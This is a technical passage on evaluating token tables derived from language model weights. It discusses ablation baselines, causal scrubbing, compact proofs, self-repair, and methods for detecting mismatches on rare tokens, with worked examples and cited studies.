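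The token table performs equally well in every row. Against the uniform baseline, a table containing only token frequencies would score 44% without any information about specific pairs. Against the unigram baseline it would score 0%, so that baseline is better for testing whether a table captures which tokens follow which. Reporting the raw losses as well lets readers apply another baseline. The raw losses also show that this table gives the actual next token, on geometric average, about a ninth of the probability the model does.

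### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

When the table replaces only one component, the baseline is the loss after ablating that component. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over some text, and resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input. Suppose the intact model's loss is 3.30 nats. The next table gives the scores of two OV tables, using invented losses for the three ablations.

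| Ablation | Loss after ablation | OV table with a loss of 3.33 | Average output in every row, loss of 3.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.50 | 85% | 80% |
| Mean | 3.34 | 25% | 0% |
| Resampling | 3.40 | 70% | 60% |

The table in the last column gives the same output whatever the head attends to, yet it scores 80% under zero ablation. Much of this head's value comes from its average output, which acts as a bias. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and need not be neutral. Mean ablation is more useful for token tables because it gives no credit for a vector shared by all the rows.

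Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling a component's output instead of replacing it with its average. It aims to test whether the output carries information relevant to the task, and resampling removes that information while keeping the outputs realistic. An average may be unlike anything the component produces. For example, if a head outputs a vector $v$ half the time and $-v$ the other half, the average is zero, which the head never outputs.

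Resampling usually gives a higher baseline loss than mean ablation. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so if the component's output goes straight to the logits and the normalisation scale stays fixed, the average loss from randomly drawn outputs is at least as high as the loss from their mean. A table will then score at least as well under resampling, as long as its loss is above the intact model's.

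The type of ablation can also change which of two explanations looks better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They ablated everything outside each circuit and scored it by the KL divergence between its output and the full model's. They then tested how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts, always using resampling. On a task of completing a range of years, the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts in 4.4% of pairs when the score used resampling, and in 53.4% when it used zero ablation. In those zero-ablation pairs, it did worse by about 26 percentage points.

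The check is biased towards resampling because it uses resampling. But resampling also failed fairly often when the circuits came from automated search methods, ranking the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs. Geng and colleagues argue that ablation gives the remaining components unusual inputs, so a circuit can score well by handling those inputs well. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of 100 cases, though they had selected these cases for being persistent. Some disagreement would occur anyway, because a circuit can be closer in KL divergence and still give the wrong answer more often. The problem should be smaller when a table replaces one head in an otherwise intact model than when tables replace many heads at once.

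Another useful test ablates the part that the explanation covers and keeps the rest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies a test of this kind, called completeness, to circuits. For a head, the researcher would subtract the table's output from the head's real output and run the model with the remainder. If the table explains the head, the loss should be close to the loss after ablating the whole head.

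### Errors that cancel

Loss recovered can be 100% even when the table's individual predictions differ from the intact model's, because lower loss in some contexts can cancel higher loss in others. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the intact model gives each a probability of 0.5 in two contexts. With the table in place, the token that comes next gets 0.8 in one context and 0.3125 in the other. The losses are 0.22 and 1.16 nats, which average 0.69, exactly the intact model's loss.

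A fraction based on KL divergence doesn't allow this. If $p$ is the intact model's distribution at a position, the fraction is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{table}})}{\text{average of } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ablated}})}$$

KL divergence is never negative, so a change at one position can't cancel a change at another. In the example, it is 0.22 nats in one context and 0.08 in the other, so the fraction computed from it is below 100%. If the model's probabilities were exactly right for the text, the average KL divergence would equal the expected rise in loss, and the two fractions would agree. They differ where the model is wrong, because changing its output can then improve its predictions.

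### How much of L10H7 is copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues used the KL-based fraction to estimate how much of L10H7's effect comes from copy suppression, the behaviour for which they had also tested the head's weight tables. They ran the model on OpenWebText and removed everything from the head's output that didn't fit their description of the head, in two steps:

- Of the vectors that the head adds up, one for each earlier token, they kept only those for the 5% of tokens that the model, at that point in its computation, considered most likely to come next. They replaced the other vectors with averages.
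- From each remaining vector, they kept only the part along that token's own unembedding vector, and only if it lowered the token's logit.

The baseline was mean ablation of the head's direct contribution to the logits. Restricting which tokens the head reads preserved 95.2% of its effect, restricting what it writes preserved 81.1%, and applying both restrictions preserved 76.9%. Most of the loss therefore comes from restricting what the head writes. For example, that restriction discards any suppression of "prison" that results from attending to "prisons", unless it lies along the unembedding vector for "prisons".

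The ablation preserved 82% of L10H7's effect when measured by average loss, but only 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss at each position. The head makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, so errors can easily cancel in the average. McDougall and colleagues also note that the head can change the logit of a very unlikely token that turns out to come next. This affects the loss but hardly affects the KL divergence.

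L10H7's 76.9% was the highest score, but the same procedure also preserved more than 50% of the KL-based effect for many other heads in the last three layers. A large part of the 76.9% may therefore reflect how much the procedure leaves in place, rather than anything specific to copy suppression.

The attention weights and the strength of each suppression came from running the model, so this was not a test of a token table. A version closer to a table test recomputed the attention using only the part of the residual stream along each earlier token's unembedding vector. It preserved 25% of the effect, even without restricting what the head writes. Changes to the method, including one that took related words into account, raised the share preserved to 61%.

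### Compensation by later layers

The L10H7 figures cover only the head's direct contribution to the logits. If a researcher removes a head's output from the residual stream, later layers may partly compensate, an effect called self-repair. Copy suppression is one cause. When L10H7 no longer suppresses a repeated token, that token remains a likely prediction, and L11H10, a similar head in the next layer, suppresses it more strongly.

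*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that such compensation occurs throughout the pretraining text but is imperfect and noisy. It attributes possibly 30% of the effect to layer normalisation. Removing a head's output can make the residual stream smaller, so layer normalisation divides by a smaller $\sigma$, which makes every other contribution to the logits larger.

Self-repair lowers the ablated loss, which can distort the score. Suppose a head's direct contribution is worth 0.10 nats, but later layers make up 0.06 of this when the head is missing. The measured gap is then only 0.04 nats. A table whose errors cost 0.05 nats would score 50% if the researcher held the later layers at their outputs from the intact run. The same table would score −25% if the later layers could respond and compensated for a missing output but not for a wrong one. Reporting both scores separates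 the table's accuracy from the rest of the model's reaction to it.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model by swapping activations that should be equivalent under that explanation. The researcher writes down which parts of the model compute which quantities. Working back from the output, a program replaces each part's activation with one from a random input that should give the same value for that part's quantity. For parts the researcher considers unimportant, the program uses activations from any random input. If the explanation is right, the average loss should stay the same.

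The usual summary is the percentage of loss recovered, measured against a baseline that pairs the model's outputs with shuffled answers. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses it to compare increasingly detailed explanations of those heads. This baseline inflates the percentage, because a confident model has a very high loss when the answers are shuffled. In a test on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, one explanation recovered 72% of the loss, but its loss was still 1.22 nats. Since 26% of the sequences were balanced, predicting a 26% chance of balance for every sequence would give a loss of only 0.57 nats.

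A researcher can use the same idea to test whether any token table of a given kind could work. Using an OV table means assuming that what a head takes from an attended position depends only on the token there. The test keeps the attention weights but replaces the vector that the head reads at "love" with the one it reads at "love" in another text, without using the table's entries. If the swaps barely change the loss but the table does badly, the entries are wrong. If the swaps raise the loss a lot, the surrounding text probably matters. A moderate rise is harder to interpret because, by the convexity argument above, a table of each token's average output could do better than random swaps.

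The test is weak for rare tokens. A token that occurs only once in the sample has no other occurrence to swap with, so it passes automatically. Causal scrubbing also compares average losses, so errors can cancel. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't rule out every incorrect explanation.

### Proofs that cover every input

Every test so far measures performance on a sample of text. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the weights to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. The transformers it studies have one attention head and no MLP, and the task is to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The QK table gives more attention to larger numbers, the OV table copies the attended number, and the direct path has little effect.

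In the OV table, the diagonal cell is the largest in its row for all but roughly the seven smallest numbers. The rows for those smallest numbers could be wrong with almost no effect on accuracy, because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs. Even when inputs are uniformly distributed, some rows of a table can have very little effect on accuracy.

A proof has to assume that anything the explanation leaves out takes the values that harm the model most, which Gross and colleagues describe as an ablation. One of their proofs only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last, and one other) because a head's output is a weighted average of rows in its OV table. Shorter proofs find the worst contribution of each table separately instead of checking every combination of three numbers.

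| Proof | Estimated operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the tables separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Bound the tables separately, with a cruder way of adding the bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models' true accuracy is 99.9% in every row, so the figures are lower only because the proofs are loose. Small errors can make a bound useless when the proof assumes they combine in the worst possible way. Approximating the whole token part of the QK table with a rank-one matrix causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices that make up the table, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

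Proofs can still help choose between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing explanations of small networks trained on group multiplication into proofs, and selected the explanation that gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs.

Bounds are much harder to prove for larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tried to derive proofs from crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but describe several layers at once. In small language models trained on children's stories, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for a whole model. Natural text adds another difficulty because no rule gives the correct next token for every possible input.

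A proof could instead bound how far a table's output can be from the component's. A bound on the worst case over all input tokens would count an error in a rare token's row as much as one in a common token's row, while an average weighted by occurrence would count it less. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) computed such bounds for transcoders, the networks that some researchers use to include an MLP in a token table. Their bounds cover only variations of a given sentence, such as replacing words with synonyms. In GPT-2, the bound on the difference between the MLP and its transcoder grew in later layers. Loose proofs were not the only reason, because the largest differences they found also grew.

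## Finding mismatch on rare tokens

An average over running text can hide large errors on rare tokens, and worst-case bounds are usually too loose to reveal them. Finding these errors requires measuring rare tokens separately, both as inputs (rows) and as outputs (columns), because a metric can give rare rows full weight and rare columns almost none. An error in the row for "Burkina" changes what the table predicts after that token, and an error in the column for "Faso" changes how much probability that token gets after other tokens.

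### How each metric weights rare tokens

For a metric computed row by row, the choice between an occurrence-weighted average and a vocabulary average determines how much each row counts, while the metric itself determines how much each column counts within a row.

| Metric | Weight of a rare input token's row | Weight of a rare output token's column |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine over a whole table of joint frequencies | Falls with the square of frequency | Falls with the square of probability |
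| Correlation of log-probabilities, row by row | Set by the average | Equal to a common token's, but errors of scale don't count |
| Correlation of surprisals in running text | Proportional to occurrences | Proportional to occurrences, and higher for surprisals far from the mean |
| Top-1 match or top-k overlap | Set by the average | None, unless the error moves a token into or out of the top k |
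| KL divergence, reference first | Set by the average | Probability times the squared error, if errors are small |
| Total variation distance | Set by the average | Proportional to the absolute error in probability |
| Loss recovered | Proportional to occurrences | Proportional to occurrences, and errors can cancel |

### Errors in the rows of rare tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, the 100 most frequent make up 90% of the text, and a token table matches the reference closely in those 100 tokens' rows but poorly in the other 900.

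| | 100 frequent tokens | 900 rare tokens | Occurrence-weighted average | Vocabulary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 1.35 |
| Top-1 match | 98% | 20% | 90% | 28% |

For nine tenths of the vocabulary, the table gets the most likely next token wrong four times out of five. The occurrence-weighted averages make the table look good, with only a few flaws. By that measure, it would recover 93% of the gap if the baseline's loss were 2.5 nats above the reference's.

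The rare rows contribute 0.15 of the 0.17 nats, so the occurrence-weighted KL divergence includes their errors. But the average doesn't show that the errors are concentrated in those rows, because a table with a KL divergence of 0.17 nats in every row would have the same average.

The vocabulary average reveals the mismatch on rare tokens here, but it can hide a mismatch on frequent ones. If the KL divergence in the frequent rows rose from 0.02 to 0.5 nats, predictions for 90% of the text would become much worse, but the vocabulary average would rise only from 1.35 to 1.40. The occurrence-weighted average would rise from 0.17 to 0.60. Reporting the frequent and rare rows separately makes a mismatch in either group visible.

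A weak row for a rare token can also accurately describe a weak component. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that induction heads copy rare tokens less reliably, although the rule they follow doesn't depend on frequency. Low diagonal scores for rare tokens in an OV table may therefore be accurate. Comparing the table with the head's measured output, separately for common and rare tokens, would show whether the low scores reflect the head's behavior or an error in the table.

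### Errors in the columns of rare tokens

In an example row, three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.09, and 100 rare tokens have 0.0001 each. The token table gives each rare token a tenth of that probability and scales up the other three to compensate.

| | Reference | Token table |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 0.6 | 0.605 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.303 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.091 |
| Each of the 100 rare tokens | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
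| All rare tokens together | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The KL divergence is 0.014 nats and the total variation distance is 0.009. The top three tokens keep their order, and the correlation between the two sets of log-probabilities is 0.9997. The row would pass on all of these measures, even though the table underestimates the probabilities of 100 of the row's 103 tokens by a factor of ten. Averaging over the vocabulary wouldn't reveal the problem, because if every row had the same error, every row would have the same good scores.

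The correlation is so high because the log-probabilities of the rare tokens all fall together, which mostly widens the gap between them and the three common tokens.

As in the earlier examples, an overestimate is easier to detect. If the table's probabilities for the rare tokens were ten times too high, the KL divergence would be 0.071 nats, about five times as large as for a tenfold underestimate, and the total variation distance would be 0.09.

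Jensen-Shannon divergence is also insensitive to the exact probabilities of unlikely tokens. It averaged only 0.008 when Narashiman and colleagues kept a model's 500 highest logits and estimated the rest with their straight-line fit.

### Evidence that models underestimate rare tokens

Several experiments suggest that errors on rare tokens often have the same sign, so they would cancel less than random errors when added up over many tokens.

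LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, needed a language whose true probabilities they could calculate. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated the text it generated as the language. They then trained new models on a million sequences from it and measured

$$\text{error}(x) = \log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{true}}(x)$$

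for 500,000 unseen sequences. The models underestimated most of these, and rarer ones more severely. Training on up to 30 million sequences reduced the error, but the improvement levelled off before the error reached zero.

Part of this result is unavoidable, because the average error over sequences drawn from the true distribution equals minus the KL divergence and so can't be positive. Rare sequences also tend to be longer, so small errors per token can add up more. The stronger evidence is that the missing probability went to corrupted sequences rather than common ones. The models overestimated sequences in which LeBrun and colleagues had randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens. The equivalent in a token table would be too little probability on rare pairs that do occur and too much on pairs that make no sense.

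*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) provides evidence about individual tokens. Its explanation starts with the gradient for a token's logit, which equals the token's predicted probability minus 1 when that token comes next, and the predicted probability otherwise. A rare token's logit therefore gets a small push down at most training steps and a large push up at a few. In plain gradient descent, these pushes balance when the average predicted probability equals the token's frequency.

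Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. This size is largest just after a rare token appears, so Adam shrinks the large update that raises the token's probability. During the long gap before the token appears again, the typical size falls, so Adam shrinks the small downward updates less. The predicted probability therefore settles below the token's true frequency.

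Kar derives how far below for RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, when the token appears at regular intervals. If $f$ is the token's frequency, $B$ the number of tokens in each training batch, and $1/(1-\beta_2)$ the number of steps over which the optimiser averages past gradients, then for long intervals

$$\frac{p}{f} \approx \frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{fB}$$

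The ratio is 0.77 when $\kappa$ is 1 and 0.03 when $\kappa$ is 10. Lowering the learning rate doesn't change it. In simulations where the token appeared at random intervals, the bias at high $\kappa$ was larger than this formula predicts.

Kar also trained a small language model on sequences in which each token depended only on the one before. The model predicts from the current token alone, so its outputs form a complete token table. The true table is also known. The second and third columns below show the average of $\log(\bar p_b/f_b)$, where $\bar p_b$ is token $b$'s average predicted probability and $f_b$ is its frequency in the training text.

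| Optimiser | Tokens expected less than once in 20 batches | Tokens expected at least once per batch | KL from the true table (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, $\beta_2$ = 0.95 | −2.72 | 0.04 | 0.228 |
| Adam, $\beta_2$ = 0.999 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.159 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | −0.22 | −0.06 | 0.094 |

With $\beta_2$ at 0.95, the rare tokens typically got about a fifteenth of the probability they should have had. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.999 removed nearly all of that bias and about half of the gap in KL divergence between Adam and gradient descent. The other half must have a different cause. Kar does not measure how much of the KL divergence comes from rare tokens.

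The effect is probably much smaller in large-scale pretraining. With 4 million tokens per batch and $\beta_2$ at 0.95, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 80 million. If a 50,000-token vocabulary followed Zipf's law exactly, even its rarest token would occur about once in 570,000 tokens. Kar expects more tokens to be affected in fine-tuning, where batches are smaller, and leaves open whether the bias is measurable in large models.

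Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step, can have a similar effect. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models on film reviews and averaged the training loss in two ways. The usual loss is an average over all positions, while the token-balanced loss is computed by averaging separately for each next token and then giving all the tokens equal weight. As weight decay rose from 0 to 1, the usual loss rose from 0.051 to 0.068 nats, and the token-balanced loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163. Per-token accuracy fell only from 98.80% to 98.71%, so a top-1 test would have missed the effect. Losses this low mean that the models had nearly memorised the reviews, and the effect could be larger or smaller on unseen text.

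The token-balanced loss is useful for token tables because it gives the columns for rare tokens the same weight as the others. To compute it, a researcher averages the table's surprisal over the places where each output token occurs, then averages those results over the vocabulary. The loss detects probability given to tokens that never occur only indirectly, through the probability they take from other tokens.

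### Errors from omitted biases and layers

The experiments above compare models with text. A table leaves out parts of the model, so it can make further errors about rare tokens, and these can have the opposite sign from the model's own errors.

One such part is the bias $\beta$ in the final layer normalisation, which adds the same scores, $\beta W_U$, to every row. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small these scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with word frequency. They removed the bias, averaged the models' predictions over 5,000 passages of web text, and measured the KL divergence between this average and the word frequencies.

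| Model | KL with the bias (nats) | KL without the bias (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without the bias, the models gave rare words too much probability and common words too little. In GPT-2 small, removing it raised the loss by about 1.2 nats, compared with 0.06 in GPT-2 XL. A direct-path table for GPT-2 small that omits $\beta W_U$ will therefore tend to overestimate rare output tokens relative to the model.

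If the omitted scores equaled 0.3 times each token's log frequency, the table would overstate the odds of a rare token against one 1,000 times more common by a factor of $1000^{0.3}$, or about 8. The error would be the same in every row, so subtracting column means would hide it.

A table for GPT-2 XL could still be wrong about rare tokens, even though the effect is small in that model. The rest of the model must supply most of the frequency information, and a direct-path table leaves out most of the rest of the model.

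Some of that information comes from the last MLP layer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) reports finding "token frequency neurons" in that layer of GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency, which moves predictions towards or away from the unigram distribution, depending on the context.

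One of these neurons, in Pythia 410M, moves predictions towards the unigram distribution by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. A table that left out this neuron would therefore tend to underestimate rare output tokens, while one that leaves out the final bias in GPT-2 small tends to overestimate them. Whether a table overestimates or underestimates rare tokens depends on which parts of the model it leaves out, so a researcher has to measure the error.

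When the scale of the scores is too large, rare tokens also come out too unlikely in most rows. In the example with 100 rare tokens, a scale only 1.27 times too large would put those tokens as far below the top token as the tenfold error did. A direct-path table that uses the raw embedding's scale can be off by far more.

These errors can also cancel out. If a model underestimates the probabilities of rare tokens relative to its training text, and the table overestimates them relative to the model, the table may match the text well. Comparing the table with both the model and the text would show that this match is a coincidence.

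### Tokens the model never saw

Some tokens never appear in the training text, usually because the developers built the vocabulary from different text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for such tokens by prompting models to repeat them. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt, even though the prompts work for normal tokens. Typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary met this test. Pythia 6.7B had 14 such tokens and GPT-J 6B had 200, despite having vocabularies of almost the same size. Pythia's tokeniser was built from the same corpus as the model's training text, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

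The weights alone give a good first indication of which tokens to check. If a model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, an unseen token's embedding gets no gradient, so it keeps its small initial length or shrinks through weight decay. If the matrices are shared, Land and Bartolo instead measure how close each token's vector is to the average vector of tokens known to be unused. In OLMo 7B, whose training text is public, both kinds of measure correlated closely with the tokens' training counts at all frequencies.

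Dividing each row of a direct-path table by $\sigma(e_a)$ makes unseen tokens harder to notice. The division cancels the embedding's small length but keeps its direction, which is still mostly random, so the row's scores are normal in size but meaningless.

An unseen token's column is more informative. Every training step penalizes the model for any probability it gives this token, so the token's scores become very low in all contexts. In Kar's experiment, tokens that never occurred had an average log-probability of −27.4 under Adam with $\beta_2$ at 0.95, or about one in a trillion. A large log-ratio between such a value and a smoothed count reflects the smoothing more than the table.

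### A procedure for testing rare tokens

The first step is to remove unseen tokens, and tokens the tokeniser can never produce, from the main comparison and report them separately. The researcher should run the remaining steps with and without rescaling the table, because any error that disappears after rescaling came from the scale.

The next step is to divide the remaining tokens into frequency bands. Pinto and colleagues used bands in which the highest frequency is three times the lowest. Ten such bands would cover a 50,000-token vocabulary that follows Zipf's law exactly, and each would hold roughly a tenth of running text. Nguyen similarly used logarithmically spaced groups to sample contexts. Applying the ten bands to both rows and columns gives 100 groups of token pairs.

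The bands should come from overall token frequency, not from the pair counts under test. Suppose a pair has a true probability of 0.001 but happens to account for one of the 20 occurrences in its row. Its measured probability is 0.05, so a table with the correct value would have a log-ratio of −3.9. If a researcher selected only the pairs that occurred, even a perfect table would seem to underestimate rare pairs. LeBrun and colleagues could group sequences by probability because they knew the true values.

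For each group, compare the total probability that the table and the reference give to it. With $A$ for a band of input tokens, $B$ for a band of output tokens and $q(b|a)$ for the table's probabilities,

$$R_{AB} = \log \frac{\sum_{a \in A} P(a) \sum_{b \in B} q(b|a)}{\sum_{a \in A} P(a) \sum_{b \in B} P(b|a)}$$

A value of −2.3 means the table gives those output tokens a tenth of the probability they should have. Grouping works well for rare pairs because it adds up their counts. If tokens followed one another at random in a text of 10 billion tokens, the group with the rarest inputs and rarest outputs would contain about 93 million occurrences, even though each pair would be expected to occur only 0.08 times. The totals are rarely zero, so they need no smoothing.

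A similar check works for a single column. In a perfect bigram table, $\sum_a P(a)\,q(b|a)$ equals $P(b)$, the token's overall frequency. Testing this takes only unigram counts, and 400 occurrences of a token are enough to estimate its frequency to about 5%. Kar made the same comparison.

The total can be right even if the table gives probability to the wrong tokens within a band. The mean signed log-ratio includes both kinds of error. Let $p_S$ and $q_S$ be the total probabilities that the reference and the table give to a set of output tokens $S$ in one row. Weighting each token by its reference probability gives

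$$\sum_{b \in S} \frac{p_b}{p_S} \log \frac{q_b}{p_b} = \log \frac{q_S}{p_S} - \mathrm{KL}_S$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_S$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions after rescaling each to add up to one within $S$. The log-ratio of the totals measures a shift of the whole band, and $\mathrm{KL}_S$ measures errors inside it. For the 100 rare tokens in the example, the two terms are −2.30 and 0, so the entire error is a shift. A mean log-ratio that is negative only because of $\mathrm{KL}_S$ is not evidence that the table underestimates the band.

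A regression can summarise the pattern across bands. Let $e_b$ be the table's log-probability minus the reference's in one row, and $v_b$ the log frequency of token $b$ minus the average log frequency over the vocabulary. The slope is

$$c = \frac{\sum_b v_b e_b}{\sum_b v_b^2}$$

A positive slope means the table underestimates rare output tokens relative to common ones. Stolfo and colleagues used the direction $v$ to separate the part of a neuron's effect that depends on token frequency. For a table, subtracting $c\,v_b$ from the scores and recomputing the KL divergence shows how much of the divergence a steady frequency trend can explain.

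The trend may not be a straight line. If the overall frequencies in the example with 100 rare tokens matched the row's probabilities, the fitted slope would be 0.29. Removing that slope would raise the KL divergence slightly, from 0.014 to 0.015 nats, because the error is a sudden drop for one group of tokens and the correction makes the probabilities of the three common tokens less accurate. Plotting the band averages before fitting a line would show the drop.

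A regression of row errors on the input token's frequency also needs to include ambiguity, meaning how widely the next-token distribution is spread. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, argue that distributions spread over more tokens need more parameters to store, take more training steps to learn and are more affected by sampling noise. Thousands of words can follow a common token such as "the", while almost always the same word may follow a rare one such as "Burkina". Greater ambiguity could therefore raise the error in the rows for common tokens and hide the effect of rarity.

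Zucchet and colleagues measure ambiguity by the exponential of the distribution's entropy, which equals $k$ for $k$ equally likely tokens. Adding the logarithm of this measure to the regression helps separate the two effects. The measure is unreliable for the rarest rows, since raw counts from 20 occurrences cannot give a value above 20. It is also uncertain which sign to expect for its coefficient. LeBrun and colleagues found that models underestimated sequences of a given probability less in languages with higher entropy, but errors on whole sequences may not behave like errors on single predictions.

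Finally, the error in each band needs comparing with the noise in the reference. If raw counts $\hat p$ come from text that didn't influence the table, then on average

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)$$

where $p$ is the true distribution. The last term is noise and is the same for every table. Splitting the documents in half gives an estimate of it for rows with plenty of data. For rarer rows, it is safer to compare two tables on the same counts, because the noise cancels in the difference. If a table has a lower KL divergence than the unigram-only baseline in some band, by more than the difference varies between samples of documents, it contains information about specific pairs in that band.

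Once the pattern is clear, adding parts of the model back one at a time can reveal its cause. If rare columns are too high in every band of rows, the final bias is the obvious part to restore first. If only rare rows are wrong, replacing raw embeddings with effective ones is a better test.

### Whether errors on rare tokens matter

Errors with so little effect on the loss can be ignored for some claims. If a researcher claims only that a table predicts ordinary text almost as well as a bigram model, the occurrence-weighted loss is the right test, and an extra 0.014 nats is negligible.

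But small errors of the same sign add up. If every row had the tenfold error in the example, the table would assign a passage of 1,000 tokens a log-probability about 14 nats too low, which makes the probability too low by a factor of more than a million. Text sampled from the table would contain a tenth as many rare tokens as real text.

Researchers also often use token tables to make claims about rare tokens. Pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" are interesting because they appear to show which names and facts the weights encode. A table that was accurate only for function words would not support such claims, nor would it help anyone searching the weights for unusual tokens that might trigger unwanted behaviour.

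If every token is weighted equally, the result may mostly measure noise. In the example with 900 rare input tokens, suppose that even a perfect table would have a KL divergence of 1.4 nats from the reference in the rare rows because the counts are small. The table's real error there would be only 0.1 nats, and 93% of the vocabulary average of 1.35 would come from noise in the rare rows. If another 1% of rows are meaningless because their tokens are unseen, and each has a KL divergence of 10 nats, they add 0.1 nats to the vocabulary average, which could exceed the error from all the other rows combined.

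Reporting results by frequency band avoids most of this problem, as long as the researcher marks the bands where the reference can't distinguish a good table from the unigram baseline. In those bands, the data can't show whether the table matches or not, and a larger corpus or more contexts containing the rare tokens would help more than another metric.
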